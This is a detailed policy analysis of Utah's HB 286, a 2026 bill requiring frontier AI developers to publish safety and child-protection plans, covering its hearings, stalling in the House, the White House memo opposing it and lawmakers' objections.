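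Most of the public testimony was about children. Seven people spoke for the bill and two spoke against it. The minutes list one other resident, Seth Stewart, as speaking "to" the bill, without recording a side. The supporters included Corinne Johnson of Utah Parents United, Melissa McKay of the Digital Childhood Institute, Kathleen Barlow of Smartphone Free Childhood US and Sarah Sanchez of Tame Your Tech.

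Some parents compared AI with social media, which they associated with anxiety and depression in children. Elizabeth Jenkins, an adviser to the Child First Policy Center, called the bill "a tool for transparency and basic accountability". Allie Terry, a co-founder of G-Rated School, said parents faced a bewildering range of choices about their children's technology and asked lawmakers to "be the adult in the room". The Utah PTA, the state's parent-teacher association, also supported the bill but does not appear among the speakers.

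### The objections of the Abundance Institute and TechNet

May Kennedy spoke for the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes technological development. She agreed that companies should be transparent about protecting children, but thought the bill's definitions were too vague to achieve this. Her main example was "severe emotional distress", one of the harms to children that companies would have had to assess and report. She said children are not good at regulating their emotions, so it would be counterproductive to let AI companies decide what the phrase meant.

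Kennedy was right that the bill did not define the term. One company could read it narrowly and report almost nothing, while another could report to the state whenever a chatbot upset a teenager. The bill narrowed the problem by covering only behaviour that would count as intentional or reckless if a person had done it. American courts are also familiar with the term from lawsuits over the deliberate or reckless infliction of emotional distress. But companies would have had to apply it to large numbers of private conversations, usually without a court's help.

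Kennedy's colleague Kevin Frazier had argued more broadly against Fiefia's two AI bills in Deseret News a few days earlier. He said companies had already shown they could improve their products quickly in response to the market, and that the bills rested on blaming AI for much deeper mental-health problems among young people. He also warned that controlling what information AI could give users might violate the First Amendment. That concern applies more to the planned chatbot bill than to HB 286, which did not restrict what a model could tell users. Frazier wanted the state to help residents "make informed decisions" instead, but published safety plans could arguably have helped them do that.

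Andrew Wood, TechNet's executive director for Colorado and the central United States, told the committee that HB 286 was too prescriptive and would make Utah "an outlier nationally". He also said the bill "improperly conflates system-level issues" such as child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). In his view, this made several provisions unworkable and would discourage companies from developing and deploying AI in Utah.

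Wood's objection depends on the difference between a model and the product built around it. A developer can test whether a model can help someone make a weapon before any customer uses it. A chatbot's effect on a child depends on the model and also on the product's design, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether it checks ages and when it ends a discussion. In their complaint, the Raines blame both ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, and the model's responses.

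The bill reflected this difference more than Wood suggested. It kept the plans and assessments for child safety separate from those for catastrophic risks. It also let each company explain in its plan how it would decide whether a model had changed enough to require a new disclosure, which made it less likely that every small update to a chatbot would require one.

Wood had a stronger point about which companies the bill covered. The bill used computing power and revenue to determine who had to protect children, but neither is a good measure of how dangerous a chatbot is to a child. A company that built a risky companion app on someone else's model could have not been covered. This is a good argument for putting child safety in a separate law with different thresholds, but it does not show that the largest developers could not have complied with HB 286.

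### Fiefia's replies

When asked whether the bill went too far, Fiefia pointed out that he had already dropped the mandatory third-party audit and the protocol standards. He said AI companies had committed to their own safety protocols, and the state was now asking them to post those protocols publicly. "No content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms," he told the committee. He also said the bill "doesn't touch development," which Cullimore disputed.

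He slightly understated the bill when he described it as a request to publish existing commitments, because companies would also have had to follow their plans or risk a penalty.

Fiefia acknowledged that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of the bill and that other states did not require one. He defended it by saying, "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe". He told Deseret News that it was also the part that had brought the bill national attention. He therefore had little reason to separate child safety from the frontier-model rules, as TechNet had implied in its objection that he should.

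### The vote

Rep. Doug Owens moved to replace the original bill with the first substitute and then to recommend the substitute to the House. Both motions passed 8 to 0, with two members absent. Reps. Paul Cutler, Doug Fiefia, Leah Hansen, Jon Hawkins, Grant Amjad Miller, Doug Owens, David Shallenberger and Troy Shelley voted yes, according to the Utah Legislature's minutes.

Reps. Colin Jack and Verona Mauga were absent for the HB 286 vote. Both were present at the start of the meeting, when all ten members approved the previous minutes, and Jack was back for the votes on the next bill. The meeting's minutes give no reason for either absence, so neither member can be counted as an opponent. Press reports called the vote unanimous, which is accurate for the members who voted.

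Fiefia's vote for his own bill was not unusual. At the same meeting, Shallenberger presented a bill on vehicle inspection fees and voted for it. HB 286 would have passed 7 to 0 without Fiefia's vote.

Two of the members who voted yes, both Republicans, had reservations. Cutler, the vice chair, who was running the meeting, said some definitions needed to be clearer, a complaint Kennedy also made. Hansen said families were also responsible for keeping their children safe, KSL reported. Their votes did not commit them to supporting the bill on the House floor, and Fiefia could still address Cutler's concern with an amendment.

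Hawkins, the committee's chair, sent the favourable recommendation to the speaker the same day (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). By 29 January, according to Ginos, HB 286 was on the House's third reading calendar, awaiting debate and a final House vote.

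## February 2026: the stop on the House floor and the White House memo

The House circled HB 286, or set it aside, on 5 February, the day it came up for its third reading, according to the Utah Legislature's list of actions. The White House memo against the bill is dated a week later, 12 February, and Axios' *Scoop*, the first news report about the memo, appeared on 15 February. So the memo can't be why the House set the bill aside, although several later accounts suggest that it was. The memo may be part of the reason the bill never came back.

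### The floor debate on 5 February

Fiefia got as far as presenting the bill to the House. He again told the story of Adam Raine and said the company had rushed out its chatbot "to beat a competitor two weeks early" and had not followed its own safety protocols, Utah Public Radio reported.

House Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, moved to circle the bill, according to Utah Public Radio. The station did not report a reason. The Legislature's list of actions has no tally for the motion, so it is unclear which members wanted the delay.

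On 17 February Deseret News (2026) reported that House leaders had cancelled a floor vote earlier in the month because of "unresolved questions". The newspaper did not list the questions, but lawmakers had already raised at least two in public that may have been among them. At the committee hearing, Rep. Paul Cutler had asked for clearer definitions, and Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore had warned in January that the bill could conflict with the December 2025 executive order.

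Circling a bill is routine in Utah and often does no lasting harm. On 18 February the House circled HB 259, a bill on parents' access to their children's medical records, according to the *21826 House Floor Time Report* (2026) from UASD, a local-government association. The House passed a new version the next day, according to UASD's *21926 House Floor Time Report* (2026). HB 286 also had plenty of time left. On 5 February, 28 days remained in the session, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group. The update covered House votes on gun liability and transgender medical care but did not mention HB 286, although the group's bill tracker lists it among the bills the group supports.

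But HB 259's own sponsor had asked for that bill's delay, whereas the majority leader requested the delay on HB 286. News reports don't describe Fiefia objecting, so he may have agreed beforehand. Either way, he would have needed a majority of the House to release the bill, which he was unlikely to get while the majority leader wanted to wait. The Legislature lists no further action on HB 286 until March.

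The House never voted on whether to pass HB 286, although the Better Utah Institute's tracker lists a "House Floor Vote" on 5 February.

### The memo of 12 February

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) consists of a short heading and one sentence. The Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with state and local governments, said it was "categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The office did not cite a law, identify the provisions it disliked or propose an amendment, and no official's name appears on the page.

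The published copy has no addressee, and reporters disagreed about who received it. Axios called it a letter to Cullimore. Deseret News, which also saw the text, wrote that the office had sent it to leaders of the Legislature. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* later described it as a memo to Fiefia. All three accounts could be true if the office sent several copies. Mintz wrote that it was sent on 15 February, but that was the day Axios published its story.

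If the memo went mainly to Cullimore, the White House chose a leader of the chamber that did not yet have the bill. The memo would also have supported the doubts he had held about the bill since at least January.

The memo had no legal force and contained no threat. The Justice Department had no Utah statute to challenge, and Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that the executive order's list of "onerous" measures was for laws, not bills. The order's grant provision could affect pending bills, but the memo did not mention grants. Deseret News nevertheless described state leaders as wary because of "the possible threat of legal action", which could have followed if HB 286 had become law.

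The White House also did not explain what it meant by its "AI Agenda". One likely source is the AI Action Plan, a strategy the administration published in the summer of 2025. NPR reporter Huo Jingnan told KUER that deregulation was the first item in that plan (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). That priority would explain why the White House dislikes state AI rules in general, but not why it singled out HB 286.

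The bill was already on hold when the White House called it "unfixable," telling legislative leaders that no version would satisfy the administration. Without that objection, Fiefia might have satisfied doubtful House members by clarifying definitions or removing requirements in the three weeks left after 12 February.

### Private pressure before the memo

Before White House officials put their opposition in writing, they had been urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. Axios reported on 15 February that they had held several conversations with him "over the past two weeks". Its source, an unnamed person who cited conversations with the White House, said the administration had offered no specific changes that could make the bill acceptable, and that one official had said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy. The White House and Cullimore's office did not respond to Axios's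 requests for comment.

Fiefia confirmed on the record that he and the White House had been talking about the bill and disagreed. He told Axios that they "did not fully align on the path forward", and told Deseret News that he had engaged with the White House on "every stage of the bill". He later told NPR that the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns. His remarks don't show whether officials refused to discuss changes, a claim that comes only from Axios's source.

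The dates leave a little room for White House influence on the circling. The two weeks before Axios's report began on 1 February, four days before the floor debate, so officials may have pressed Fiefia to drop the bill before Snider moved to circle it. But Axios did not date the individual conversations, and all of them could have taken place after 5 February.

An earlier conversation would not prove that White House pressure caused the circling either. Axios described pressure on Fiefia, who wanted a vote, but did not report any contact between the White House and Snider before the debate. House leaders could have learned of the administration's view from Fiefia or Cullimore, or guessed it from the executive order. They could also have stopped the bill over its definitions alone. White House pressure is a plausible cause, but the available evidence does not establish it.

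There is better evidence that the memo helped *keep* the bill on hold. By 17 February, House Speaker Mike Schultz was saying the House would keep talking to the White House about HB 286, while promising to move forward with HB 438, Fiefia's other AI bill. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for HB 286, told Axios in March that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". McKay had an interest in blaming the White House, but her explanation fits the dates, because leaders still had time to revive the bill when the memo arrived.

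Many accounts merged these two stages. Utah Public Radio wrote that the White House had sent the memo "just days earlier" than Snider's motion, but the memo came a week after it. KSL wrote that Washington blocked the bill "in the final days of the session", about a month after the House had put it on hold. KUER concluded that the memo seemed to have worked, but then reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February.

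The text of *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (Cabrera, 2026) makes a weaker claim than the headline. Cabrera wrote that the bill could remain circled for the rest of the session after the White House called it unfixable. The article does not attribute the circling to the memo, but a reader who did not know the dates could easily assume that link. NPR reported that Fiefia himself said the bill never got a vote because of the memo. The memo could explain the lack of a vote in the weeks after 12 February, but not on 5 February.

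### The dispute over the child-safety exception

Supporters of the bill accused the White House of breaking a promise to leave state child-safety laws alone. They mostly blamed David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto and the main advocate of the December 2025 executive order. Sacks had said of children's safety, "We're not pushing back on that", according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

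Soon after Axios published the memo, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it more proof that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way" (MacKenzie, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*). Carson had some reason to suspect Sacks, because Sacks had publicly criticised California's SB 53, the model for much of HB 286. But the memo doesn't name Sacks, and Carson offered no evidence that Sacks had ordered it.

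An opinion article in Deseret News (2026), republished by the Institute for Family Studies, made the accusation at greater length. It argued that Trump voters had objected to the executive order, that the White House had offered them a compromise in which it would not use its new powers against child-safety rules, and that it had "abruptly reneged" by opposing HB 286. The article pointed out that the White House had justified the order as a defence against "woke" regulation in Democratic states, but the first state to face serious pressure was Utah, which is reliably Republican.

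The article overstated what the order promised. The order's child-safety exception limits only what advisers may propose to Congress, so lobbying against a state bill did not violate it. KUER made a similar mistake when it called child safety an exception to "federal preemption" without explaining that this meant a proposed law. The memo left Utah free to pass the bill, so it was not preemption, although MacKenzie implied that it was.

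Sacks's remark gives the critics a stronger argument. "Not pushing back" on child safety would ordinarily include not lobbying against it, and the memo was plainly pushback. But much of HB 286 was not about children. In the first substitute, the Utah Legislature described it as a bill about "transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier artificial intelligence models". Its summary listed public safety plans as well as child protection plans, and no promise about children's safety covered plans for catastrophic risks.

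Critics often blurred this distinction. MacKenzie's headline called HB 286 a "Kids AI Safety Bill", and KUER called it an "AI child safety bill". Fiefia had encouraged this description by beginning his presentations with Adam Raine. Describing the bill this way made the memo look like a clearer breach of Sacks's promise than it was.

Model Republic argued that both parts of the bill met Sacks's own standards. Sacks had complained that a "patchwork" of state rules would burden companies, especially small startups. But HB 286 mostly spared smaller companies, closely followed SB 53 and could accommodate federal reporting rules. Sacks had also praised New York's governor for bringing that state's RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Model Republic argued that Fiefia deserved the same credit for following an existing law, and that Sacks had no reason to object to the child protection plan because he had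 promised to leave child safety alone.

This is a good argument against each objection separately, but the two defences cover different provisions. The catastrophic-risk rules added little to the patchwork, but Sacks's promise didn't cover them. It did cover the child protection plan, which a company might have had to write just for Utah. The White House could have objected to either part without contradicting everything Sacks had said, and it never specified which one it meant.

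The critics' best evidence is the White House's claim that the bill could not be fixed. If the catastrophic-risk rules had been the only problem, officials could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the child protection plan. Axios's source said they had suggested no changes, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting state child-safety laws.

Separating the two parts would have taken some work, however, because they shared definitions, reporting rules and penalties, and the child-safety rules applied only to companies that had also built frontier models. Fiefia also had HB 438, which the White House did not mention in the memo. Officials might have wanted to kill HB 286 while accepting narrower protections for children.

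Some conservatives in Utah agreed with the White House without relying on the executive order. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning Utah think tank, told Deseret News that HB 286 went beyond the laws of California and New York and would be very difficult to comply with. He called it "the opposite of what Utah leadership was looking for last year". By contrast, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies called the memo an "incredibly aggressive move" and asked why AI alone should be exempt from safety testing. The bill, however, did not require models to pass any test.

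Toscano also disputed that national security could justify the memo. Sen. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them. Toscano told KUER that Sacks had pushed to loosen export controls on Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a much greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. This bears on Sacks's consistency, but it doesn't show whether the bill posed a risk.

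### What the White House said afterwards

In late February, after supporters of the bill put up billboards criticising Sacks, an unnamed White House official responded to questions about Utah by saying the administration "fully supports child safety" and had "never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026).

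An official speaking on background gave NPR nearly the same answer after the bill died. NPR noted that the official did not comment specifically on the memo.

Taken literally, the statement and the memo are compatible, since opposing one bill is different from telling Utah that it could not protect children. But the official did not address the complaint that the administration had rejected the whole bill, including its child-safety rules. The official also did not tell lawmakers what kind of child-safety bill the White House would accept.

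### How Fiefia and Cox responded

Fiefia was conciliatory at first. "I appreciate the White House's engagement on this issue," he told Axios, and said he hoped to find "common ground" that would let AI flourish while protecting children. Two days later he told Deseret News that the memo was part of a "refining process" and that the White House was one of many stakeholders whose views lawmakers would consider.

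He went further in an interview with KUER, saying he did not think the White House was trying to shut the bill down. "I see this as a future partnership and dialogue that will continue," he said. This was a generous interpretation, since the White House had called his bill unfixable in the memo. But he still needed House leaders to let the bill return to the floor, and he had to get HB 438 through the same Legislature. A public fight with a Republican president could have made both harder.

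Fiefia stood by his arguments for HB 286, including those unrelated to children. He reminded Deseret News that suspected Chinese government operators had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in cyberattacks on 30 organisations. Even if White House pressure stalled the bill that session, he said, lawmakers around the country had to find a way to achieve its goals. When KUER asked whether he accepted that the bill was unfixable, he replied that "this will just be the beginning" of AI regulation.

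Gov. Spencer Cox objected more openly to federal interference. At a Politico event in Washington about a week after the memo, he said regulation "should be left to the states". But he distinguished companies developing models in competition with China from those "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He said he would step in against the latter and that the Supreme Court would support him. Cox defended Utah's right to regulate chatbots without endorsing HB 286. The bill's child protection plans matched what he said states should do, but its rules on catastrophic risk applied to the development work he seemed more willing to leave alone.

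## The reasons lawmakers gave, checked against the bill

Few Utah lawmakers publicly explained their doubts about HB 286. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore did so three weeks before the White House memo of 12 February. He worried mainly that the bill would affect how companies develop AI. National security came up only after the memo, when two lawmakers described it as a White House concern.

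| Lawmaker | When and where | Stated reason | Before or after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Kirk Cullimore, Senate majority leader | Interview published 22 January | The bill could shape how companies build models and conflict with the intent of the December 2025 executive order | Before |
| Rep. Paul Cutler, committee vice chair | Committee hearing, 27 January | Some definitions needed to be clearer | Before |
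| Rep. Mike Schultz, House speaker | Remarks to reporters, about 16–20 February | The bill put instructions to the federal government on national security into state law | After |
| Sen. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor | Reply to a question, second half of February | The White House had national security concerns | After |
| Sen. Dan McCay | Interview, April | The bill went beyond child safety and would have driven AI innovation out of Utah | After |

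Cutler's complaint is the easiest to check, and the bill's gaps on "severe emotional distress" and self-harm support it. But a short amendment could have fixed both gaps, and Cutler voted for the bill anyway.

### Whether the bill regulated AI development

Cullimore told Deseret News that HB 286 could influence how companies create future models, instead of only addressing the effects of existing ones. He thought the bill needed work so that it would not dictate how companies develop AI, but he did not rule out passing it. He was commenting on Fiefia's original version, but the substitute left every duty unchanged, so his objection applies to both.

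Five days later, Fiefia told the House committee the opposite. "It doesn't touch development, which means it doesn't stifle innovation," he said, according to Cabrera.

Taken literally, Fiefia's claim was wrong. The bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or *started* to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. So a company with enough revenue would have needed a public safety plan while its first large model was still in training. The plan would have had to cover both testing for dangerous capabilities and extensive in-house use, which can happen long before customers see the product.

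The bill also required the company to "implement" and "comply with" what it wrote, which would have let the state enforce a company's decisions about how to train a model. Suppose a developer's plan said that if a partly trained model proved good at designing pathogens, engineers would remove the relevant material from the training data and start again. If the engineers found the material but continued training without removing it, the company would have broken Utah law and could have owed up to $1 million for a first violation.

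But the company would have chosen that promise itself, and it could easily have changed it. A developer that revised its plan would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change, but it would not have needed to ask permission or give notice beforehand. In the example, the company could have deleted its promise to start again, continued training, and told the public up to a month later. The bill set no standard for a good justification, and the main deterrent to weakening a plan would have been embarrassment.

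One drafting choice gives Cullimore's objection more force. A plan had to describe "how" the developer "applies mitigations", "uses third parties" to assess risks and incorporates national and international standards. This wording can mean two things:

- The company must describe whatever it does on each subject, even if it does very little.
- The company must actually do each of these things, and then describe how.

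Under the second interpretation, a developer that never used outside evaluators would have broken the law even if it openly admitted this. HB 286 would then have required certain safety practices but left the details to the company. Fiefia told the committee that he had removed a mandatory third-party audit, which suggests he intended the first interpretation. The attorney general could still have argued for the second in court. Changing "how" to "whether and how" would have settled the question and met part of Cullimore's concern.

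The child-safety rules fit Cullimore's standard much better. They covered how a model behaved towards minors in a chatbot the developer was already running or about to launch, so they mostly concerned effects on users. In the same interview, Cullimore said he expected the Senate to support HB 438, Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots, because it focused on consumer protection. He did not say whether he would accept HB 286's child protection plan on the same grounds.

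Cullimore was therefore right that HB 286 would have influenced development, but "dictate" is too strong for a bill that would have let companies write and rewrite their own rules. Lawmakers who worry about officials making technical decisions had little to fear from it, but those who think a state should not be able to penalise a company over its training decisions at all had a reason to oppose it, even though the company would have set the terms.

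### Whether it conflicted with the executive order

Cullimore's second point was that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order". The wording was careful, because the order did not bind the Utah Legislature. The bill could not violate the order, but it could still work against what Trump wanted.

Cullimore was probably right about the order's intent. Trump wrote in it that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as KUER quoted it, and presented state regulation as an obstacle. The White House confirmed three weeks later that it considered HB 286 contrary to its agenda. The order's child safety exception does not change this, because it did not protect state laws directly.

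Supporters could answer that HB 286 let the Office of AI Policy accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules. This concession was limited, because the office could also refuse. The bill had no similar provision for its rules on safety plans, penalties or whistleblowers, although Congress could have overridden them all.

Fiefia may also have worsened the conflict by modeling his bill closely on California's SB 53. Axios pointed out that similar disclosure rules in both states could become a de facto national standard as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. The administration wanted to write the national standard itself, so it would have had little reason to welcome a Republican state copying California's rules.

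Cullimore may also have had a practical worry, though he did not raise it in the interview. Senate leaders believed that the White House no longer meant to challenge Utah's approach to AI in court, and he saw HB 286 as a departure from that approach. Passing the bill could have exposed existing Utah laws to a challenge that the state seemed to have avoided.

A bill's conflict with the president's intent is also no evidence of whether it would be good for Utah. Many lawmakers, including Cullimore and Schultz, had signed the June 2025 letter against a federal moratorium. Cullimore's position was at least consistent, because he had accepted even then that Washington could reasonably restrict state rules on AI development. For him, the question was therefore whether HB 286 was such a rule.

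He does not appear to have explained his view again after the memo, so it is unclear whether he still thought further work could save the bill.

### National security

Schultz gave the fullest version of the national security objection about a week after the memo. He said he could understand some of the administration's concerns when states start "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

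McKell was more guarded. He told a reporter that the White House had expressed national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, KUER reported. As the bill's Senate sponsor, he had a strong interest in finding out what they were. He may have been keeping a conversation confidential, or officials may never have given him the details.

Both men were describing someone else's objection, and neither identified a provision. The White House did not mention national security in the memo. The administration may have raised it privately, as McKell indicated, but the public has only these two second-hand accounts.

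#### What the bill said about the federal government

HB 286 placed duties on AI developers and Utah's Office of AI Policy, not on the federal government. The bill generally protected federal interests where they came up. It excluded lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact published documents to protect national security. The state office could consider national security when deciding which reports to share, and it had to omit from its annual report anything that would compromise national security.

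Schultz's remark described the bill's text incorrectly. The exclusion for federal activity was already in the original text of 19 January, so Fiefia did not add it in response to the memo.

#### The risk of giving secrets to a state office

HB 286 would have sent sensitive information to a small state office, and the safeguards for that information were weaker than they first appear. This is a better national security argument against the bill, but Schultz and McKell did not make it.

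A large developer's quarterly report on its internal use of models could reveal that an unreleased model had become capable of serious cyberattacks, or that the company was struggling to control it. A foreign intelligence service would value either fact. Companies would also have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights.

The bill's right to redact for national security applied only when a company "publishes documents", not when it sent reports to the state. The office could have kept those reports from the public under Utah's public-records law, but it would still have held the information. The bill allowed the office to consider national security when passing reports on to the Legislature or other agencies, but did not require it to.

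If a foreign government stole the weights of a model that an American company was running for a federal agency, the bill would have given the company 15 days to inform the Utah office, even if federal investigators wanted to keep the theft quiet for longer. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not have exempted the company, because the theft is not federal activity and the duty to report stolen weights did not depend on a catastrophic risk. Federal secrecy laws would have taken priority over the state's deadline, but they might not have covered everything the investigators wanted to protect.

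This weakness is real but modest. The quarterly reports were only summaries, and California already required similar ones, so Utah would also have received much the same information. Fiefia could have fixed most of the problem without changing the bill's purpose, by extending the redaction rule to reports and allowing a delay when federal investigators requested one. If this was what worried the White House, it is hard to see why officials considered the bill "unfixable".

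#### The security of model weights

The rules on protecting model weights would probably have helped national security more than they harmed it. The bill would have required companies to describe in their public plans how they kept the weights of unreleased models safe from outsiders and their own staff. Too much detail could help a thief, but companies could have redacted the published plans on cybersecurity and national security grounds. The rest of each plan would still have been a binding promise to guard the models that foreign governments would most like to steal.

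As with the rest of the plan, however, the bill did not set a minimum standard.

#### The race with China

The White House may have used "national security" broadly, to include staying ahead of China. NPR reporter Huo Jingnan told KUER that the administration sees AI as this generation's space race. In that case, anything that slows American developers is a security problem, and the objection is another version of Cullimore's concern about development.

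HB 286 would have slowed companies only a little. They would have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model, but the bill set no waiting period, so they could have done both on the same day. Longer delays would have come mainly from testing that companies promised in their own plans. Fiefia accepted that speed mattered. He told Deseret News that innovation was "important for national security" but that the country could not "lose our children at the same time".

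Schultz's words do not fit this interpretation well, since he complained about states instructing the federal government, not about delays to private companies. Without more detail from him, McKell or the White House, nobody can tell which concern they had in mind.

#### Schultz's promise of further study

Schultz also said the House would continue studying HB 286, but he did not identify any question that more study would answer.

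After the session, Fiefia told KSL that he would work "with industry and stakeholders during the interim", the months between sessions, to refine the approach. He did not mention any commitment from House leaders to bring the same bill back.

### Whether it would have driven AI business out of Utah

McCay, a Republican senator whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary, thought it was good that HB 286 had died. "It would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he told the Associated Press (Butler Eagle, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI, a Utah Republican disagrees*, 2026). He said he was sceptical of "anyone trying to scare society into regulations", and mentioned fire, the wheel, cars and the internet as inventions that had not ruined society.

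McCay noted that the bill went beyond child safety, citing its whistleblower protections and public disclosure of risks. This was a fair correction to how Fiefia had presented the bill, but it isn't a reason to reject the bill unless one believes that a state should regulate AI only to protect children.

His prediction about Utah's economy is much harder to defend. HB 286 would not have applied to most of the companies that might build an AI industry in the state. MyAdvice, a Park City company mentioned in KSL's coverage, makes AI systems for doctors, dentists and lawyers. The bill would have placed no duties on such a company unless it trained its own frontier model. It would also have left the state's sandbox for testing new products unchanged.

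KSL suggested that good regulation could help local firms, arguing that clear legal standards build trust faster than companies' marketing. Shawn Miele, MyAdvice's chief executive, said that some potential clients "absolutely do not trust AI yet". He did not say that HB 286 would have won them over, and the bill's rules on frontier models would have affected their view of a dental chatbot only indirectly.

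The largest developers could not have escaped the bill simply by avoiding Utah. KSL described the bill's duties as applying to companies "deploying those systems in Utah", but the text had no such limit. It defined developers by computing power and revenue, not by where they had offices or customers. Utah's courts would have needed some connection between a company and the state before they could penalise it, but a chatbot popular with Utah teenagers would probably have provided one, even if the company had no office there.

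Cabrera reported that Republican leaders also feared laws on AI development could push companies to leave the country for looser rules. HB 286 alone would have given them little reason to leave. California had applied nearly the same catastrophic-risk rules since 1 January, and it is home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three developers KSL named as examples. For a company with at least $500 million in revenue, Utah's additions to those rules would have been a small burden compared with moving abroad.

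A milder version of McCay's argument is plausible. Utah had advertised itself as a state that worked with AI companies and avoided heavy rules. A company choosing where to open an office or test a product might have taken HB 286 as a sign that this was changing, even if the bill would have applied to it anyway. TechNet had made a similar prediction at the January hearing. McCay offered the Associated Press no evidence that the effect would be large enough to drive the industry out.

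His remarks are also poor evidence of why the bill stalled. He made them in April, after the session had ended, and he sat in the Senate, which never received the bill from the House.

### Governor Cox's position

Gov. Spencer Cox's view of what states should regulate was close to Cullimore's. He is sometimes counted on the other side of this dispute because he said in February that AI regulation "should be left to the states", but he was objecting to federal interference.

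Cox had set out his position at a state AI summit on 2 December 2025, before Fiefia introduced HB 286. He told technology executives there that government should not tell companies how to develop AI, but that it became the government's business once they used the technology to give his child "a sexualized chat bot", according to Cabrera's *‘States must act’* (2025). He said he would much prefer Congress to pass a law, but that states had to act if it could not. He listed AI companions, deepfakes, data ownership and the use of AI in health care among his plans for the 2026 session, but not safety plans for frontier models.

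Cox went slightly further at the Politico summit on 19 February. "Let's regulate it to make sure they don't destroy humankind," he said, adding that he saw no contradiction between this and using AI for people's benefit, according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). His statement is broad enough to cover catastrophic risks, but he did not say which government should write the rules or what the rules should require.

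Route Fifty's report on the speech did not mention HB 286. KUER placed Cox's remarks beside the memo, and Mintz quoted him while discussing the bill's prospects, so readers could think he supported it. None of the three quotes him endorsing HB 286 by name.

### Leaders who gave no public reason

House Majority Leader Casey Snider, whose motion set HB 286 aside, does not appear to have explained it publicly.

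Senate President Stuart Adams does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill either. On its 2026 priorities page, the Utah Senate describes "a deliberate approach to implementing safeguards without stifling innovation" and praises the 2024 law that created the state's AI office. Fiefia said much the same about HB 286, so the Senate's statement does not show how its leaders would have voted on the bill.

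## Late February to 6 March 2026: the effort to revive the bill and its end

By the last week of February, HB 286 had been on hold for about three weeks. Fiefia could not release it without a majority in the House, so the bill's supporters tried to win over legislative leaders, and later the White House, before the session closed on 6 March.

### The parents' letter

Nine parents wrote to Gov. Spencer Cox and the leaders of both legislative chambers, including Schultz and Cullimore, asking them to reconsider the bill. All nine had children who were harmed or died after extended use of AI-driven platforms, according to Deseret News (2026). They wrote as members of ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety reforms.

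Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Ogden, Utah, sent the letter. Her son, Mason Edens, died by suicide in November 2022. DeSerio is suing over his death and believes TikTok's algorithm drove him to it. She said the videos TikTok recommended to him changed over 13 days from encouraging messages about depression to depictions of suicide.

HB 286 would have covered general-purpose AI models and chatbots, not the systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, so it would not have applied to those videos. The parents were arguing by analogy. Lawmakers had trusted social media companies to police themselves, and the parents saw "the same deadly cycle" starting with AI. The analogy is a reason to act early, but it does not show that published safety plans would have protected children.

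The parents called the bill "the bare minimum", Cabrera reported, and stressed that it would not tell companies how to develop their systems. They also complained that the White House had offered no specific objections, legal arguments or amendments, and wrote that officials who would not discuss the bill on its merits had "not earned the authority to kill it". The White House had no such authority, and Utah's elected leaders, to whom the parents had written, could still have brought the bill to a vote.

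### Billboards aimed at David Sacks

The Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, bought digital billboard ads in downtown Salt Lake City. Its policy director, Melissa McKay, told Axios that the group had paid a "few thousand dollars" for two designs, which would rotate among four sites for a week. In one, the group told David Sacks, the White House adviser, to "stay away from our AI transparency bills" and said that Utah families supported HB 286. The other read "90% of Utahns support AI transparency and child safety legislation".

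The second slogan matched the January poll more closely than Fiefia's press release had, because it claimed support for a type of legislation rather than for HB 286 itself.

McKay borrowed a word from the memo to say that Utah families "categorically reject" such pressure from Sacks, whom she called "an unelected Silicon Valley adviser". A White House official replied only in general terms that the administration supported child safety, and did not say what was wrong with HB 286. The billboards got national coverage but put no direct pressure on the leaders who were holding the bill, and Sacks had no vote in the Utah House.

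About a dozen child-safety organisations, led by McKay's group, wrote to those leaders in the same week, saying that "nothing in the bill runs counter to the priorities of the Republican Party". A Republican White House had just called the bill contrary to its agenda, so this was true only if the party's priorities differed from the president's. The organisations tried to show that they did by reminding legislators that some of the constituents who wanted the bill were Trump supporters.

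### The conservative case in the newspapers

The Deseret News opinion article that accused the White House of reneging on child safety also appealed to Utah Republicans' sense of loyalty. It accepted that lawmakers should not defy their party's leaders needlessly, but argued that "loyalty should go both ways" and that lawmakers owed more to their voters, families and consciences.

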